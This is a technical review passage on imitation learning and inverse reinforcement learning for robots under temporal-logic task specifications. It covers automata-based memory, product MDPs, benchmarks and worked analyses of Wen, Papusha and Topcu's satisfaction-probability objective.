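In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) consider an environment that changes after training. They point out that if the expert's states in the new environment never overlap with those in the old one, even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine what the expert would do there. They therefore allow the policy to stop. The learner gets full demonstrations from the old environment and recordings from the new one that show the expert's states but not its actions. It picks one policy that fits the demonstrations and a small set of others that fit them equally well. The robot follows the first policy until one of the others would choose a different action, and then stops.

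If the robot on the 3-by-3 grid compared all 4,096 policies that fit its demonstrations, it would stop in every unvisited cell. Goel and colleagues prove that comparing a much smaller set is enough to keep the loss before stopping low, while the robot rarely stops in the old environment. But their measure leaves out any loss after the robot stops. That suits a car that can pull over but not one that stops in the middle of a motorway, and neither car reaches its destination.

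### Why inverse reinforcement learning fails differently

With IRL, a robot that knows the transition probabilities can plan its way back after an error. If it strays into the centre of the grid and plans with a reward of −1 per move, it heads for the goal, and the error adds only two moves.

But the demonstrations don't determine the penalty for red, and from the centre, going up and then right is as short as going right through the red cell and then up. If the learner has set the penalty for red to zero, both routes are worth −1.9, and the choice depends on how the planner breaks ties. With IRL, the robot can therefore reach the goal efficiently from a state the expert never visited and still violate one of the expert's requirements. If the environment changes, the planner also needs the new transition probabilities.

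### The Labyrinth benchmark

In many tests of imitation learning, the policy hardly leaves the states in the demonstrations. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) illustrate this with MountainCar, a standard test in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. They recorded one successful series of actions and replayed it in 100 new episodes, regardless of the state. The average score was −104.87, better than the −110 that counts as solving the task.

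Their own benchmark, Labyrinth, uses mazes with different walls for training and testing. The software computes a code from each layout and uses it to reject duplicates within and across sets. The main experiment used 100 mazes each for training, validation and testing, all five by five cells. The start was always in the lower left corner and the goal in the upper right. The demonstrations were shortest routes, and the policy saw an image of the whole maze with its own position marked.

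Gavenski and Rodrigues compared six methods, including cloning and DAgger. GAIL trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and SQIL uses reinforcement learning with a reward for the expert's recorded moves. BCO and IUPE learn from recordings of states without actions. The table gives the percentage of mazes in which each method reached the goal. The last column gives results for a new starting cell with the walls unchanged.

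| Method | Training | Validation | Test | New start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 | 62 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 | 68 |
| BCO | 70 | 2 | 3 | 73 |
| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 | 80 |

DAgger could query the expert only in the training mazes. It did much better than cloning there, but in the test mazes its lead was only two mazes out of 100. This fits the theory, because the expert's answers help with the policy's own errors but provide little information about layouts absent from training.

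The results for new starts overstate how well the methods handle unvisited states. A shortest route between opposite corners covers at least 9 of the 25 cells, so the expert had probably passed through some of the "new" starts. Many were also closer to the goal than the original start was. When both the start and the goal moved, all six methods failed in every maze. The goal was in the upper right corner in every demonstration, so a policy that ignored the goal marker and headed for that corner would have fitted the data as well as one that followed the marker.

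The low test scores are partly due to short training, since cloning solved only 37% of the mazes it had trained on. With ten times as much training, it solved 100% of the training mazes and 34% of the test mazes. With a larger image network, ResNet-18, it solved 100% and 53%. So the gap is smaller than it appears in the table, but a policy that solved every training maze still failed in almost half of the new ones. Breadth-first search, a planning algorithm, solves any of these mazes if it knows the walls and the goal. None of the six methods plans this way, so the benchmark does not test the kind of IRL that plans with known dynamics.

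### Robot arms in new starting poses

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten pre-trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Changing only the arm's initial pose lowered every model's success rate. π₀ dropped from 94.2% to 6.6%, and even the most robust model, UniVLA, fell from 95.2% to 50.3%.

Newer systems can do far better, but progress is uneven. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with changed starting poses for a model fine-tuned on the benchmark's official demonstrations. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 60.8% for another recent model, ABot-M0, which solves 96.8% of the original tasks. The ΔWAM model's success rate falls to 60.9% when the camera moves instead of the arm.

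## Turning a formula into a memory of task progress

If the labels are right, a formula gives a correct verdict on any trajectory, including one through states that the expert never visited.

A temporal-logic formula is evaluated over a whole trajectory, but a robot has to choose its next move partway through one. For many tasks, the right move depends on what the robot has already done as well as where it is.

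### When the current cell is not enough

Suppose a robot has to visit both green cells in either order and then go to yellow, without ever entering red. It starts between the green cells, and the run ends at yellow.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | green 1 | start | green 2 |
| Bottom | red | yellow | red |

The expert goes left to green 1, back to the centre, right to green 2, back to the centre and down to yellow, so it takes three different actions in the top centre cell. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current cell has to pick one. If it picks "left", the robot moves between the centre and green 1 forever, and if it picks "down", the robot reaches yellow too early.

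A random policy does a little better. Behavioural cloning would copy the expert's frequencies and choose left, right and down with probability 1/3 each. The robot then succeeds if its first move is not down (probability 2/3) and it later visits the other green cell before going down (probability 1/2), so it succeeds 1/3 of the time. If the policy goes down only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between left and right, the success rate rises to 97%, but the robot passes through the centre 100 times on average instead of three.

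Large robot models have this problem too. In *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that must press a button the number of times shown on a card at the start of the run. After the first press, the camera image is the same whether the robot should press again or stop. Most models that turn images and instructions into actions use only the current image or a short stretch of recent ones. Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent write a program that keeps an explicit record of the task's progress and steers one such model, π₀.₅. The average success rate on 12 simulated tasks rose from 41.3% to 60.1%. They had picked tasks that the model failed for lack of memory, so the gain applies to tasks of that kind.

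Another option is to give the policy its entire history, but this makes the problem of unvisited states worse. *BPP* (2026) reports that policies trained on raw histories recognised the stage of the task accurately in the training data but failed badly on the histories that arose in use.

On the six-cell map, there are 4²⁰ (about a trillion) possible sequences of 20 moves, and recordings can cover only a tiny fraction of them. But for this task, a robot needs to distinguish only six kinds of history.

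### From formula to automaton

A deterministic finite automaton can track these six kinds. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a transition function δ. Whenever the robot enters a cell, the function takes the automaton's current state q and the cell's labels L(s) and returns the next state, δ(q, L(s)). Some states are accepting, and a trajectory satisfies the formula if it takes the automaton to one of them.

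To build the automaton, a program works out what remains of the formula after each label. The main rule concerns "until". "A until B" is true now if B is true now, or if A is true now and "A until B" is true from the next position on. Applied to "not red until goal", the rule gives three cases:

- If the label is "goal", nothing remains to be done, and the automaton moves to success.
- If the label is "red", no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the automaton moves to failure.
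- If neither label holds, the same formula remains, and the automaton stays where it is.

The six-cell task needs a longer formula. Let "clear" stand for ¬red ∧ ¬yellow. Visiting green 1, then green 2, then yellow is

clear U (green1 ∧ (clear U (green2 ∧ (¬red U yellow)))).

The full formula joins this with "or" to a copy in which green 1 and green 2 are swapped. If the program treats equivalent remainders as one state, it ends up with six. The table gives the next state for each label, and a cell without a label leaves the state unchanged.

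| Current state | green 1 | green 2 | yellow | red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None visited | Green 1 only | Green 2 only | Failure | Failure |
| Green 1 only | Green 1 only | Both | Failure | Failure |
| Green 2 only | Both | Green 2 only | Failure | Failure |
| Both | Both | Both | Success | Failure |
| Success | Success | Success | Success | Success |
| Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |

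Here is the automaton's state along the expert's route and along a route that skips green 2:

| Position | Expert's cell | State | Other robot's cell | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | top centre | None visited | top centre | None visited |
| 1 | green 1 | Green 1 only | green 1 | Green 1 only |
| 2 | top centre | Green 1 only | top centre | Green 1 only |
| 3 | green 2 | Both | yellow | Failure |
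| 4 | top centre | Both | | |
| 5 | yellow | Success | | |

The second robot avoids red and finishes on yellow, and every cell on its route also appears in the expert's demonstration. It fails only because it visits them in the wrong order.

Wen and colleagues use the same six states for their ten-by-ten map, but their printed formula for the goals, ((¬y) U (F g1 ∧ F g2)) ∧ F y, is weaker than their automaton. If a robot visits both green cells at any point, "eventually green 1 and eventually green 2" is true from the start, so the "until" places no restriction on yellow. A robot that could leave yellow could visit it before the green cells and still satisfy the formula. The formula and the automaton agree on this map only because the robot cannot leave yellow.

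It is easy to tell when a robot on a grid has reached a green cell, but when a robot relies on cameras, recognising that a stage is over can be the hardest part. In *RMBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on nine simulated tasks that require memory. When they removed or replaced parts of their own policy, they found that the main bottleneck was detecting the end of a subtask, not storing what had happened.

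### Combining the automaton with the environment

The product model is an MDP whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Its transition rule is

T̄((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment determines where the robot goes, and the label there determines the automaton's next state. Suppose the floor is slippery, so a robot that moves right from green 1 reaches the top centre with probability 0.9 and slides down into red with probability 0.1. In the product model, the same move leads to (top centre, green 1 only) with probability 0.9 and (red, failure) with probability 0.1.

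The top centre cell now corresponds to several product states, and a policy can choose a different action in each. The robot can go left or right if it has visited neither green cell, towards the other if it has visited one, and down if it has visited both. This policy depends only on the current product state, but Kwon and colleagues point out that it amounts to a policy with finite memory in the original environment.

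The learner translates a demonstration by running the automaton along the recording and attaching the automaton's state to each step, so the expert does not need to know about the automaton. The expert's three actions in the top centre become "left" in (top centre, none visited), "right" in (top centre, green 1 only) and "down" in (top centre, both). These actions no longer conflict, so a cloned policy can reproduce the whole route. The automaton is deterministic, so each recording has exactly one translation, of the same length.

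Wen and colleagues put the first step of every demonstration in the automaton's initial state, whatever its label, while Kwon and colleagues apply the first label straight away. This makes no difference for a demonstration that starts on a blue cell. But if a robot starts on green 1, the definition of LTL requires counting that cell as visited, and only the second convention does so.

### What memory does not fix

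The product model adds states, some of which the expert may not have visited. On the six-cell map, the expert enters four cells. The product model has 36 states, 12 of which the robot can reach if runs end at success or failure, and the expert's demonstration covers six of those 12. If the robot slips to the right on its first move, it lands on a cell the expert visited, but in the state "green 2 only", which the expert was never in. When it returns to the centre, it has no recorded action to copy.

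With IRL, the product model allows rewards that a map of cells cannot express, such as a bonus for reaching yellow after both green cells. Suppose each move has a reward of −1, γ is 0.9 and success earns a bonus. Going straight down to yellow gives a total discounted reward of −1, while the expert's five moves give about −4.10 before the bonus. The expert's route is better if the bonus is more than about 4.72, because the bonus is discounted by 0.9⁴ and must make up a difference of 3.10.

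The demonstration sets no upper limit on the bonus, and a value near the lower limit can be dangerous elsewhere. Suppose the learner settles on 5, and a robot on a larger map is ten moves from success and one move from a red cell. Completing the task gives a return of 0.9⁹ × 5 − 6.51, or about −4.6, while driving into red ends the run with a return of −1, so the robot drives into red. The automaton correctly classifies this as failure, but the learned reward doesn't penalize it enough. When Wen and colleagues used the product model without further changes to the learning objective, success was still least likely in the upper right region, where they had no demonstrations.

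### How quickly the model grows

The ten-by-ten map has 100 cells, so with six automaton states the product model has 600 states. This is still small, but the number of automaton states can grow quickly as the task becomes more complex.

If a robot has to visit n goals in any order, the automaton needs a separate state for each set of goals that the robot may have visited so far, which makes 2ⁿ states. For example, suppose one robot has visited goals 1 and 2 and another has visited only goal 1. If both then visit all the goals from 3 onwards, the first has finished and the second has not, so the automaton cannot have been in the same state for both. *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, by Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński, proves that 2ⁿ states is the minimum for "eventually" goals joined by "and", even for automata that may choose between several next states.

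Ten goals therefore need 1,024 automaton states, and on 100 cells the product model has at least 102,400. Each further goal doubles this number. A fixed order is much cheaper:

| Ten goals on 100 cells | Automaton states | Product states |
|---|---|---|
| In one fixed order | 11 | 1,100 |
| Two separate sequences of five | 36 | 3,600 |
| In any order | 1,024 | 102,400 |

But a fixed order rules out routes that may be shorter, such as going to the nearest goal first. The translation program can also add unnecessary states. For two separate sequences of three goals, the minimum is 16 states, but the two programs that Cichoń and colleagues tested produced 25 and 31.

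In the worst case, the number of automaton states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi prove that some co-safe formulas of length n need an automaton with at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)) states to recognise all their good prefixes, and that 2^(2^O(n)) states are always enough. (Ω and O hide constant factors.) The rewriting procedure is consistent with this upper bound. A formula of length n has at most about n parts, and what remains of it after rewriting is a combination of those parts using "and" and "or". With n parts, there are at most 2^(2^n) combinations that differ in meaning.

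The lower bound comes from tasks in which the automaton must store a set of codes. Suppose a sequence lists binary codes of k digits and must end by repeating one of them. There are 2^k possible codes, so 2^(2^k) different sets of codes may have appeared. That is 256 sets for three digits and more than four billion for five. Few robot tasks look like this, and the doubly exponential growth rarely appears in practice.

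Kupferman and Lampert, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, show that singly exponential size is enough for an automaton that recognises at least one good prefix of every satisfying trajectory. However, their automaton is nondeterministic, so one label may allow several next states, while the product model's transition rule needs exactly one.

Kwon and colleagues save storage by computing each pair in the product model only when the robot reaches it, instead of building the whole model in advance. The robot still has to learn what to do in each pair it may encounter.

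### Reward machines

A reward machine is a closely related construction for reinforcement learning. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite automaton that also outputs a reward function at every step, depending on its current state. In one example, a robot must collect coffee and mail in either order and take both to an office. This task has the same structure as the one with two green cells and a yellow cell. The reward for entering the office depends on what the robot is carrying, so it is a function of both position and machine state.

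The designer writes the rewards, or a program derives them from a formula, so the learner does not have to infer them from demonstrations. This removes the ambiguity about the size of the bonus, but the designer now has to choose that size well. *RM-VLM* (2026) extends the approach to machines built from task descriptions in ordinary language.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use the machine to get more training examples from each move. A robot that walks to the office without coffee earns nothing, but it would have earned a reward if it had been carrying coffee and mail. Because the learner knows the machine's rules, it can work out what the move would have led to in every machine state and learn from all of these cases at once. In the coffee and mail task, each move provides four examples instead of one.

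This works because the machine state doesn't affect where a move takes the robot, though it does affect which move an expert would choose. A recording of the expert going left from the top centre shows where moving left leads, whatever the robot has visited, but it is evidence of the correct action only if the robot has not yet visited either green cell.

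## Adding the probability of task success to the learning objective

The product model tracks how much of the task is done, but IRL can still fit the demonstrations with a reward that makes driving into red worthwhile. In *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, Wen, Papusha and Topcu therefore used the formula a second time, in the learning objective. As the learner adjusts the reward, their method computes how likely the resulting policy is to satisfy the formula and favours rewards that make success more likely.

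The inputs are an MDP with known transition probabilities, the demonstrations, a set of features and a co-safe formula. After building the product model and translating the demonstrations into it, the program repeats four steps:

1. Compute a policy from the current feature weights.
2. Measure how probable this policy makes the expert's actions.
3. Compute the probability that the policy satisfies the formula.
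4. Adjust the weights to improve a combination of the two.

In the equations below, s is a state of the product model, so it includes the automaton's record of progress.

### From feature weights to a policy

The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a), and the program learns only the weights θ. The policy is a softmax of the action values, which means that the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s, a). The entropy-regularised expert in the identifiability theorems follows the same rule, but its Q includes a bonus for acting randomly. Wen and colleagues leave the bonus out. Their Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a and then following the softmax policy:

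Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over next actions. The policy depends on Q and Q depends on the policy, so a program can start from a guess and update each in turn until the numbers stop changing.

The iteration in this kind of IRL may never converge. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) introduced the approach in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. They left open whether the iteration converges when runs have no time limit, and stopped it after 100 rounds. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, then found an MDP with two states and two actions in which the same rewards fit two different sets of Q-values, and a standard learning algorithm jumped back and forth between them.

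A set of weights therefore doesn't always determine a policy. In the example, the policy was 16.55 times as sensitive to differences in value as the one Wen and colleagues use, but multiplying all the weights by 16.55 has the same effect. Nothing in their results suggests the problem occurred on their map, but their equations don't rule it out.

### Making the demonstrations probable

Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for the weights under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. In practice, the program minimises the negative log-likelihood

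J_demo(θ) = −Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the state-action pairs in the demonstrations. An action to which the policy gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.95 adds only 0.05.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use a five-by-five grid to show how this can reveal what the expert avoids. The expert takes one of many shortest routes to the goal, one that misses all the puddles. If the learner gave puddles the same reward as dry ground, the softmax policy would spread its probability over all the shortest routes. Giving puddles a lower reward makes the routes through them less likely, which leaves more probability for the expert's route. Under the learned reward, that route has a probability of about 0.17.

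The method can therefore infer a penalty from something the expert never did, if the alternative was attractive enough for the expert's avoidance to be informative. It can also overestimate how strongly the expert prefers an action. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, the likelihood keeps rising as that action's value increases relative to the others, so there may be no finite best weight. Wen and colleagues mention that a penalty on large weights may therefore be necessary.

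### The satisfaction-probability equation

Let y(s) be the probability that a robot in state s will satisfy the formula if it follows the policy. There are three cases:

- y(s) = 1 if the automaton has reached success.
- y(s) = 0 if no sequence of moves from s leads to success.
- Otherwise, y(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ T(s, a, s′) y(s′).

The last line averages the satisfaction probability over the policy's possible actions and their outcomes. If, in some state, the policy enters red with probability 0.7 and otherwise completes the task at once, then y = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

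If the robot can also stay where it is, y appears on both sides of the equation. Suppose it stays with probability 0.5, enters red with probability 0.35 and succeeds with probability 0.15. Then y = 0.5y + 0.15, so y is again 0.3. A program can find this number by starting at 0 and applying the equation repeatedly, which gives 0.15, 0.225, 0.2625 and so on, approaching 0.3. It can also solve the equations for all states together as a linear programme.

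The second case is necessary because the averaging rule doesn't determine y in dead ends. A robot that has entered red stays in the failure state forever, so the rule would only give y = y there, which any number satisfies. Setting y to 0 in every dead end leaves exactly one solution for a given policy.

Unlike the value of a policy, y has no discount, so a success after 100 moves counts as much as one after five. The equation also covers every state in the model, including those the expert never visited, so the program can evaluate the policy in the upper right corner without a demonstration there.

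### The combined objective

The program minimises

J(θ) = J_demo(θ) − μ g(y),

where μ is a positive number that sets the importance of the formula and g is a function that grows with the satisfaction probabilities. The minus sign is correct, because a higher satisfaction probability should lower the quantity that the program minimises. In the experiment, g is the sum of the probabilities. Wen and colleagues describe it as a sum over initial states, although the formula they print sums over all states of the product model.

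We can see what the second term does in the earlier state where the policy enters red with probability 0.7. Suppose the reward for entering red falls by a penalty w and the other action keeps its value.

| Penalty w | Probability of entering red | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

If the expert never came near a red cell, changing w hardly affects J_demo, so likelihood alone doesn't favour 8 over 0. With any positive μ, the combined objective favours 8. Even a very small μ can have a large effect on behaviour in unvisited states, because the demonstrations don't favour different behaviour there.

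When the demonstrations conflict with the specification, the trade-off between the two terms depends on μ. The objective sets no minimum for the satisfaction probability, so the designer can't choose it in advance, though the program can report it for the finished policy.

### The derivatives, and the one that is approximate

The program adjusts the weights by gradient descent, so it needs to know how J responds to a small change in each weight. Such a change affects Q in two ways. It alters the rewards, and it alters how often the policy will take each later action. Wen and colleagues keep the first effect and drop the second by treating the policy as constant when they differentiate Q:

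∂Q(s, a)/∂θᵢ ≈ fᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) Σ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′)/∂θᵢ.

Suppose the next state offers two actions, worth 2 and 0. The softmax policy takes the better one with probability 0.88. If that action's value rises slightly, the approximation raises the state's value by 0.88 times as much. The correct factor is 1.09, because the policy also shifts towards the better action. If the better action leads by 10 instead of 2, the two factors are almost equal. The approximation is therefore likely to be good in states where the expert's action has a large lead and worse where no action stands out, which may include states the expert never visited.

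The derivative of the policy follows from that of Q:

∂π(a | s)/∂θᵢ = π(a | s) [ ∂Q(s, a)/∂θᵢ − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)/∂θᵢ ].

The sum is a weighted average over actions, so if every action's value rises by the same amount, the bracket is zero and the policy stays the same, as it should.

The derivative of y needs the same bracket. *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications* (Wen, 2019), a doctoral thesis that repeats the 2017 method, omits the weights π(a′ | s) from the bracket in this derivative. If all four actions rise in value by 1, the printed bracket gives 1 − 4 = −3 instead of 0, so a program that used it would follow the wrong gradient. The omission is probably a misprint, since the equation just before it includes the weights.

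Wen and colleagues also call J_demo convex in the weights θ, which would mean that gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor solution. J_demo would be convex if Q were linear in θ, but Q also depends on θ through the policy. Gradient descent may therefore stop at weights that are better only than those nearby.

A later method in Wen's thesis avoids some of these difficulties. It replaces the policy's average value, Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), with log Σ exp Q(s′, a′), which restores the bonus for acting randomly. Any set of rewards then has exactly one solution for Q, and the approximate derivative above becomes exact. Asadi and Littman recommend an operator that differs from this one only by a constant when both have the same sensitivity.

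### The ten-by-ten grid experiment

Wen and colleagues tested the method on their ten-by-ten map. The robot has to visit both green cells and then yellow without entering red, and no demonstration enters the upper right corner.

The reward has five features:

- **Demonstrated move:** 1 if the action appears in a demonstration in that state, and 0 otherwise.
- **Success:** the probability that the action completes the task.
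- **Progress:** the probability that the action brings the automaton to "green 2 only" or "both" for the first time.
- **Red:** minus the probability that the action leads to a red cell.
- **Time:** −1 for every move before success.

The program derives the success, progress and red features from the automaton's transitions. The definition of progress, which is the same in the paper and the thesis, is odd because it leaves out "green 1 only". A robot therefore collects the progress reward twice if it visits green 2 first but only once if it visits green 1 first, although the formula allows either order.

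The experiment compares three cases:

1. **IRL alone.** The learner sees cells and labels but has no formula or automaton. Since it can't measure success or progress, those features become the probabilities of reaching yellow and of reaching a green cell.
2. **IRL in the product model.** The learner has the automaton and all five features but still only maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations.
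3. **Combined objective.** Everything is as in case 2, except that the learner also maximises the satisfaction probabilities, with μ = 0.01.

For each finished policy, Wen and colleagues computed the probability of satisfying the formula from every initial state. The thesis gives these figures:

| Case | Lowest probability | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| IRL alone | 0.0000000069 | 0.304 |
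| IRL in the product model | 0.430 | 0.954 |
| Combined objective | 0.962 | 0.999 |

With IRL alone, the robot did best in the lower right of the map, where it could easily join a demonstrated route, and worst in the upper middle. From the worst start, it would succeed about once in 145 million runs. In the product model, the worst region was the upper right corner. Adding the formula to the objective cut the average failure rate from 4.6% to 0.1%, and the failure rate from the worst start from 57% to 3.8%.

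### Learned weights on green and red cells

The weights may explain why the first two policies failed. A positive weight on the red feature penalizes entering red, because the feature is negative. Likewise, a positive weight on time penalizes each move.

| Feature | IRL alone | Product model | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated move | 8.52 | 9.61 | 10.20 |
| Success (yellow in case 1) | 4.27 | 2.31 | 1.89 |
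| Progress (green in case 1) | −0.04 | 2.74 | 3.96 |
| Red | −0.82 | −0.01 | 8.19 |
| Time | 3.73 | 2.32 | 1.89 |

With IRL alone, the learned reward for reaching a green cell was zero, although every demonstration visits both green cells. The learned reward for entering red was slightly positive, so if two moves were otherwise equal, the robot would choose the one into red about 2.3 times as often.

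In the product model, the learner learned a positive reward for visiting green cells, but the weight on red was still practically zero. The robot still avoided red most of the time, probably in part because entering red puts the automaton in a failure state, after which the robot can no longer earn the rewards for progress and success. This indirect penalty was too weak to keep the robot out of red in the upper right corner.

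With the combined objective, the penalty for red rose to 8.19. Other things being equal, the robot would now choose a move into red about 3,600 times less often than a safe one.

The first feature helps explain why the learner learned so little about red from likelihood alone. Suppose the expert has two equally good moves, one of them into red, and takes the safe one. Without the first feature, the policy gives the expert's move a probability of 0.5, and a penalty of 3 for red raises this to 0.95. With the feature giving demonstrated moves a reward of 8.5, the expert's move has a probability of 0.9998 even without a penalty. A penalty for red can hardly raise this further, so the learner has almost no incentive to find one.

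Wen and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the learner may simply follow the demonstrations wherever it can, and they call the result overfitting. The feature in effect rewards the robot for copying the expert, and it has the largest weight in all three cases. In unvisited states it is zero for every action, so it affects behaviour there only by drawing the robot back towards the demonstrated routes, even if red cells are in the way. The reward centroid, which gave the expert's actions a higher reward than all others, had the same effect on the 3-by-3 grid.

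### The effect of varying μ

Wen and colleagues repeated the third case with values of μ from 0.000001 to 0.1, running each setting three times. The negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations stayed between roughly 11.5 and 12.1, but they report that the average satisfaction probability was very sensitive to μ. They conclude that the extra term is necessary.

The second case is the same as setting μ to zero. Its average probability of success was already 0.954, so the extra term could add at most 0.046. The stronger evidence for the term comes from the worst start, where the probability rose from 0.430 to 0.962.

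This improvement barely reduced the probability of the demonstrations. If the sum in the objective covers only the initial states, of which there are at most 100, the formula term improved by at most 0.01 × 100 × 0.045 = 0.045 between the second and third cases. If gradient descent also found the best weights for the combined objective, the negative log-likelihood can't have risen by more than that, so the demonstrations became at most about 4% less probable, while the penalty for red rose from 0 to 8.19. The demonstrations therefore fit a reward with no penalty for red almost exactly as well as one with a heavy penalty, and the formula determined which reward was learned.

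### How much the comparison supports

The increase from 0.304 to 0.954 is hard to attribute to any one change, because the second learner has both memory, which the first lacks, and different features. Since the first learner can't record which green cells it has visited, it would struggle with this task even if demonstrations covered the whole map, so its failure doesn't isolate how IRL behaves in unvisited states. A fairer baseline would have recorded the visited green cells without using the features derived from the formula.

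The second and third cases share their features, memory and demonstrations and differ only in μ. Comparing them isolates the effect of the combined objective, but only for a feature set in which one feature rewards copying. Without that feature, likelihood alone might have produced a penalty for red, as it did with the puddles, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

The third learner was trained to increase the probability of satisfying the same formula used to evaluate it, so the result shows that the optimisation worked and that the features were rich enough to express a safe policy. The probability of 0.962 is still informative, because the program calculates it from the model rather than estimating it from a few lucky runs. But it can't show whether the formula describes what people want or whether the labels are right.

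The experiment also did not include a planner that uses the formula without demonstrations. The method assumes known transition probabilities, so such a planner could directly compute the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. If every move has its intended result and every start has a safe route, that policy always succeeds. The demonstrations then help only in choosing among successful routes. Wen and colleagues measured how well the final policy fits the demonstrations, but they had no expert routes from the upper right corner to compare with the robot's behaviour there.

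All the results also come from one map, used for both training and testing. Wen notes in her thesis that the 2017 work did not examine whether a learned reward would carry over to new environments. The first feature certainly would not, because the demonstrations contain no moves on a new map.

### A later test on new maps

A second experiment in the thesis addresses this gap. The robot had to reach three kinds of object in a fixed order and avoid obstacles. It learned from 100 demonstrations on one map, and the tests used maps with the objects and obstacles in random places. A neural network computed the reward from the action, the automaton's state and the colours of the 3-by-3 block of cells around the robot. For each new map, the program planned a policy with the learned reward.

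This method satisfied the task on the new maps with a probability close to 1. IRL without the automaton did badly on both the training map and the new maps. Behavioural cloning with the automaton's memory did well on the training map but badly on the new ones.

In this experiment, Wen used the satisfaction probability only to evaluate the finished policies, not to train them, so the extra term in the 2017 objective is not always necessary. But the conditions were favourable, because Wen generated the demonstrations from a hand-designed reward that depended on the same 3-by-3 blocks the network received, so the network had exactly the information it needed. With 5-by-5 blocks, it generalised less well from small numbers of demonstrations.

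### The Army Research Laboratory's follow-up

The US Army Research Laboratory tried the 2017 method in a more realistic setting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with High-Level Task Information (Year 1)* (Lennon, 2021) describes the aim as having robots learn new behaviour from human teammates while verifiably meeting mission specifications. For example, demonstrations could teach a vehicle which terrain to prefer. A formula can mark dangerous areas, which a demonstrator who always keeps to good terrain doesn't distinguish from merely inconvenient ones.

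The researchers added the method to the laboratory's software for autonomous robots and tested it in a simulation of Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base. Lennon estimates that a grid of this environment would measure about 250 by 250 cells, or 62,500, compared with 100 on the original map. With a six-state automaton, the product model would have 375,000 states.

The simulation also had no ready-made grid. The robot maps its surroundings and classifies the terrain with its sensors as it drives, so the researchers first had it explore the area and then extracted a grid from the result. The terrain labels could change as the robot moved, but the 2017 method assumes a fixed and correct labelling function, and its satisfaction probabilities mean little without one.

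The robot could learn to prefer roads to grass while staying out of areas the specification ruled out. However, Lennon gives no success rates and reports that the behaviour taught by the demonstrations was not reliable. The cause was unclear, but the robot may have been uncertain about the terrain, or the learned behaviour may not have transferred between regions of the map. Lennon also stresses that the policy applies only to the map the robot trained on.

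The project also included work on using neural networks to compute the reward. One method, which learned the structure of the task as well as the reward, took between 2,000 and 10,000 training iterations on a 14-by-14 grid. Lennon judged that this would require too much computation for the larger simulation, especially since nobody knew whether the result would transfer, and that line of research was dropped.

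The project continued its parallel work on robots that can't observe their full state. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues reformulated the problem for this setting in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Partial Information*. Their tests included a small maze where the robot senses only the walls next to it. In *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to models with tens of thousands of states and to a wheeled robot in a detailed 3-D simulation. They also replaced the bonus weighted by μ with a constraint that the satisfaction probability reach a chosen minimum. Policies learned with a specification outperformed those learned without one, and the gap widened with fewer demonstrations.

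## Requiring a minimum probability of success

The 2017 objective gives a bonus for a higher probability of satisfying the formula but sets no minimum. With a constraint, the learner looks for the policy that best fits the demonstrations among those that satisfy the formula with probability at least λ, for example 0.9.

Suppose that at one junction the expert took a detour around red in 7 of 10 recordings and drove through it in the other 3. If x is the probability that the learned policy takes the detour, a learner with a bonus minimises

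−7 log x − 3 log(1 − x) − μx.

With 10 recordings and μ = 10, x is 0.84. With 100 recordings in the same proportions, the same μ gives only 0.72, because the likelihood term is ten times as large and the bonus hasn't changed. A constraint of x ≥ 0.9 gives 0.9 in both cases. To get the same result with a bonus, a designer would have to find the right weight, which is about 22 for 10 recordings and 222 for 100.

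A constraint can also be impossible to meet. If the floor is so slippery that even the best policy succeeds only 85% of the time, no policy satisfies a constraint of 0.9, whereas optimizing with a bonus for success still produces a policy. Once a policy reaches 0.9, the constraint also provides no incentive to reduce failures below one run in ten.

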